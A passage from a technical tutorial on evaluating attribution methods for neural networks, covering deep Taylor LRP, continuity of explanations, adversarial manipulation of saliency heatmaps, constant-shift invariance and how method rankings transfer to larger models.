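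The positive-share rule belongs to the second case, because its root points depend on the activations. A small experiment tested whether the root points behind the common rules are valid, using a network with three layers of ten units, random weights and no positive biases. For LRP-γ with $\gamma = 1$, only 39% of the root points had the same gradient as the input, which is a minimum requirement for being in the same region. About 14% had the same output as the input, so there was no change in output to explain. This is enough to refute a general claim that the root points are valid, but an untrained toy network can't show how often they fail in practice.

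The dispute doesn't change the rule's measured behaviour, because the arguments for its conservation and continuity don't depend on a Taylor expansion. But the critique removes the theoretical reason to think that this smooth, conserving heatmap is the right one among the many possible heatmaps.

### Should the explanation of a steady output be steady?

Montavon and colleagues assume that nearly identical inputs with nearly identical outputs should get nearly identical explanations. Sengupta and colleagues make a similar requirement their first axiom, and use weather forecasting as an example. Few people would rely on an explanation of a forecast if small, routine variations in the data changed the explanation substantially but hardly changed the forecast.

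The opposing argument is that sensitivity analysis fails the continuity test because it describes the network accurately. If an explanation is meant to show how the network's score responds to a tiny change in each pixel, the gradient is exactly right. In a ReLU network, that response jumps at the border between linear regions, so a method that shows a smooth transition there is wrong.

Both sides are right about different questions, as $\max(x_1, x_2)$ shows:

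| Quantity | At (1.01, 1.00) | At (1.00, 1.01) |
|---|---|---|
| Slope for a tiny increase in each input | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| Average slope for an increase of 0.1 | (1, 0.9) | (0.9, 1) |
| Drop in output when the input is set to 0 | (0.01, 0) | (0, 0.01) |
| Share of the output under deep Taylor LRP | (0.51, 0.50) | (0.50, 0.51) |

Only the slope for a tiny increase jumps. The other quantities change smoothly but differ from each other. Setting either input to 0 hardly changes the output because the other input compensates, while deep Taylor LRP gives each input about half of the credit.

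The jump matters to someone who needs the exact local slope, for example to search for adversarial examples or to find out why a network is hard to train. A slope that holds only within a distance of 0.005 does not help someone who wants to know which strokes led to the label "2". Even people who ask about sensitivity usually have a realistic size of change in mind, such as a slightly thicker stroke. The effect of a change of fixed size is continuous whenever the network's output is continuous.

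The evidence for a label can change even when the network's output stays steady, though. Suppose one part of a network recognises a "2" by its upper curve, another by its base, and the network's score for "2" is the larger of the two parts' outputs. As the digit moves, the part that sets the score can change while the score stays at 10. An explanation that moves from the curve to the base then reflects a real change in the network. How quickly it should move is partly a matter of convention, because near the switch either part alone would have been enough. The continuity score always counts a fast change as a fault, so it is more useful to readers who want to know what supports the label than to those who want to know how the network switches between its parts.

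### Changing the heatmap without changing the output

A smooth translation curve is little evidence of how an explanation responds to other small changes to the image. In *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, Ghorbani and Abid (2017) searched for changes invisible to people that would alter the explanation as much as possible without changing the predicted label. On ImageNet and CIFAR-10, they obtained very different heatmaps from gradient maps, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT.

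Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, altered images to produce heatmaps they had chosen in advance. Barely visible changes to a photo made its heatmap display the words "this explanation was manipulated", while the network's output stayed approximately the same. They traced this weakness to the geometry of the function the network computes, and derived an upper limit on how far an attacker can change an explanation.

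A function of two inputs shows how geometry makes this possible:

$$f(x) = x_1 + 0.01 \sin(10{,}000\, x_2).$$

The second term never changes the output by more than 0.01, but its slope swings between −100 and 100. At $x_2 = 0$ the gradient is $(1, 100)$. Moving $x_2$ by only 0.0003 changes the gradient to $(1, -100)$ but leaves the output the same. If a translation test varied only $x_1$, the gradient would stay constant and the continuity score would be 0.

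The translation test has the same limitation. Sliding a digit sideways moves the image along a single curve in a 784-dimensional space, while an attacker can move it off that curve in any direction. Testing more digits or adding random noise covers a little more of the space, but an attacker searches for the worst direction, which random samples are unlikely to include.

A continuity score from the translation test cannot rule out attacks, because it is only a lower bound on the true maximum over all images. For gradient methods in ReLU networks, there is usually no finite maximum. If the true maximum were 3.2 for a heatmap with a total relevance of 10, an attacker who changed every pixel by about 0.01 would move the image by roughly 0.3 and could change the heatmap by at most about 1 in the L1 norm, a tenth of the total.

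Selectivity scores from unmodified images don't expose this attack either. Pixel-flipping on the manipulated image might, since removing the pixels that spell out a message in the explanation should lower the classifier's score no faster than removing an arbitrary patch of the same shape.

### Adding a constant to every pixel

Explanations can also change when the network's output stays the same. In *The (Un)reliability of Saliency Methods* (2017), Kindermans and colleagues added a constant to all MNIST pixel values and adjusted the biases of the first layer to cancel it. The output for every digit was unchanged, yet some attribution methods produced different heatmaps.

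The four-pixel example shows why. If we subtract 1 from every pixel, ink is stored as 0 and background as −1. To keep its scores the same, the network needs an additional bias of 11 and becomes $3x_1 + 2x_2 + x_3 + 5x_4 + 11$. Its score at $(0, 0, 0, -1)$ is still 6.

| Method | Ink 1, background 0 | Ink 0, background −1 |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity analysis | 9, 4, 1, 25 | 9, 4, 1, 25 |
| Gradient × input | 3, 2, 1, 0 | 0, 0, 0, −5 |
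| Deep Taylor LRP (pixel rule) | 3, 2, 1, 0 | 3, 2, 1, 0 |

Gradient × input now gives no relevance to any ink pixel. Sensitivity analysis doesn't change because the slopes are the same. The pixel rule of deep Taylor LRP is also unaffected if its lowest and highest values shift with the pixels. Integrated gradients is unaffected if its baseline shifts too, but a baseline fixed at 0 would now be an all-white image instead of a black one.

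This also affects the scores. When the test blackens the pixels, the AUC of gradient × input rises from 7 to 9, the same as for the stroke copy, because the three ink pixels now tie. On the continuity test, its jumps move from the ink to the background, since a jump at a pixel is proportional to the pixel's value. A poor score for gradient × input may therefore be due more to the number chosen for black than to the method, so the description of any comparison should include that number.

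### From MNIST to larger models

The mathematics also applies to larger ReLU networks. Greater depth usually makes gradients more erratic and makes the positive-share rule lose more information about the class. As long as no bias is positive, greater depth should therefore widen deep Taylor LRP's lead in continuity, but part of that increase would come from the lost information, not from better explanations.

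Rankings of methods carry over much less well between datasets. In the comparison by Maeß and colleagues, SmoothGrad came last at pixel-flipping on MNIST but tied for first on ImageNet. A likely cause is the digits' blank background, whose pixels are 0, since few pixels in photographs are exactly 0. Photo classifiers also usually receive standardised pixels, so 0 is an average colour instead of black.

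Sengupta and colleagues found that gradient-based and Shapley-based explanations were often unstable on data other than digits: small colour photographs, brain recordings, motion-sensor data and Norwegian electricity demand. But their index depends on scale unless the explanations are normalised first. Dividing every relevance by 100 would reduce an average change of 1 to 0.01 and raise the index from 0.50 to 0.99. They also average over ordinary variations instead of looking for the worst case, so a good result on their benchmark doesn't show that explanations would stay stable under attack.

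The choice of measure can also change the conclusion for larger models. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) describes a randomisation test on a transformer-based image classifier. The heatmaps before and after randomisation looked more alike under Pearson correlation, which uses the scores themselves, than under rank correlation. The paper still concludes that the similarity is low enough to show that its heatmaps reflect the model, but a reader with a stricter threshold could disagree.

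Sarpong and Commey describe the same difficulty across the field, where evaluations on identical benchmarks have produced incompatible conclusions about which method is most faithful. Krishna and colleagues compared six attribution methods on four tasks and found that the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that no attribution method can satisfy all of a short list of reasonable requirements, so better benchmarks won't remove all the disagreement.

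Many transformers also use smooth activation functions instead of the ReLU in the tutorial's network, so their gradients can be steep but don't jump. The largest continuity ratio is then finite over any bounded set of images, and it levels off as the steps shrink instead of growing without limit. After ordinary training, the vision transformer that Mehrpanah and colleagues tested also had much more stable gradients than their ResNet-50, so the weakness of gradient methods on the tutorial's "2" may be much milder in such models.
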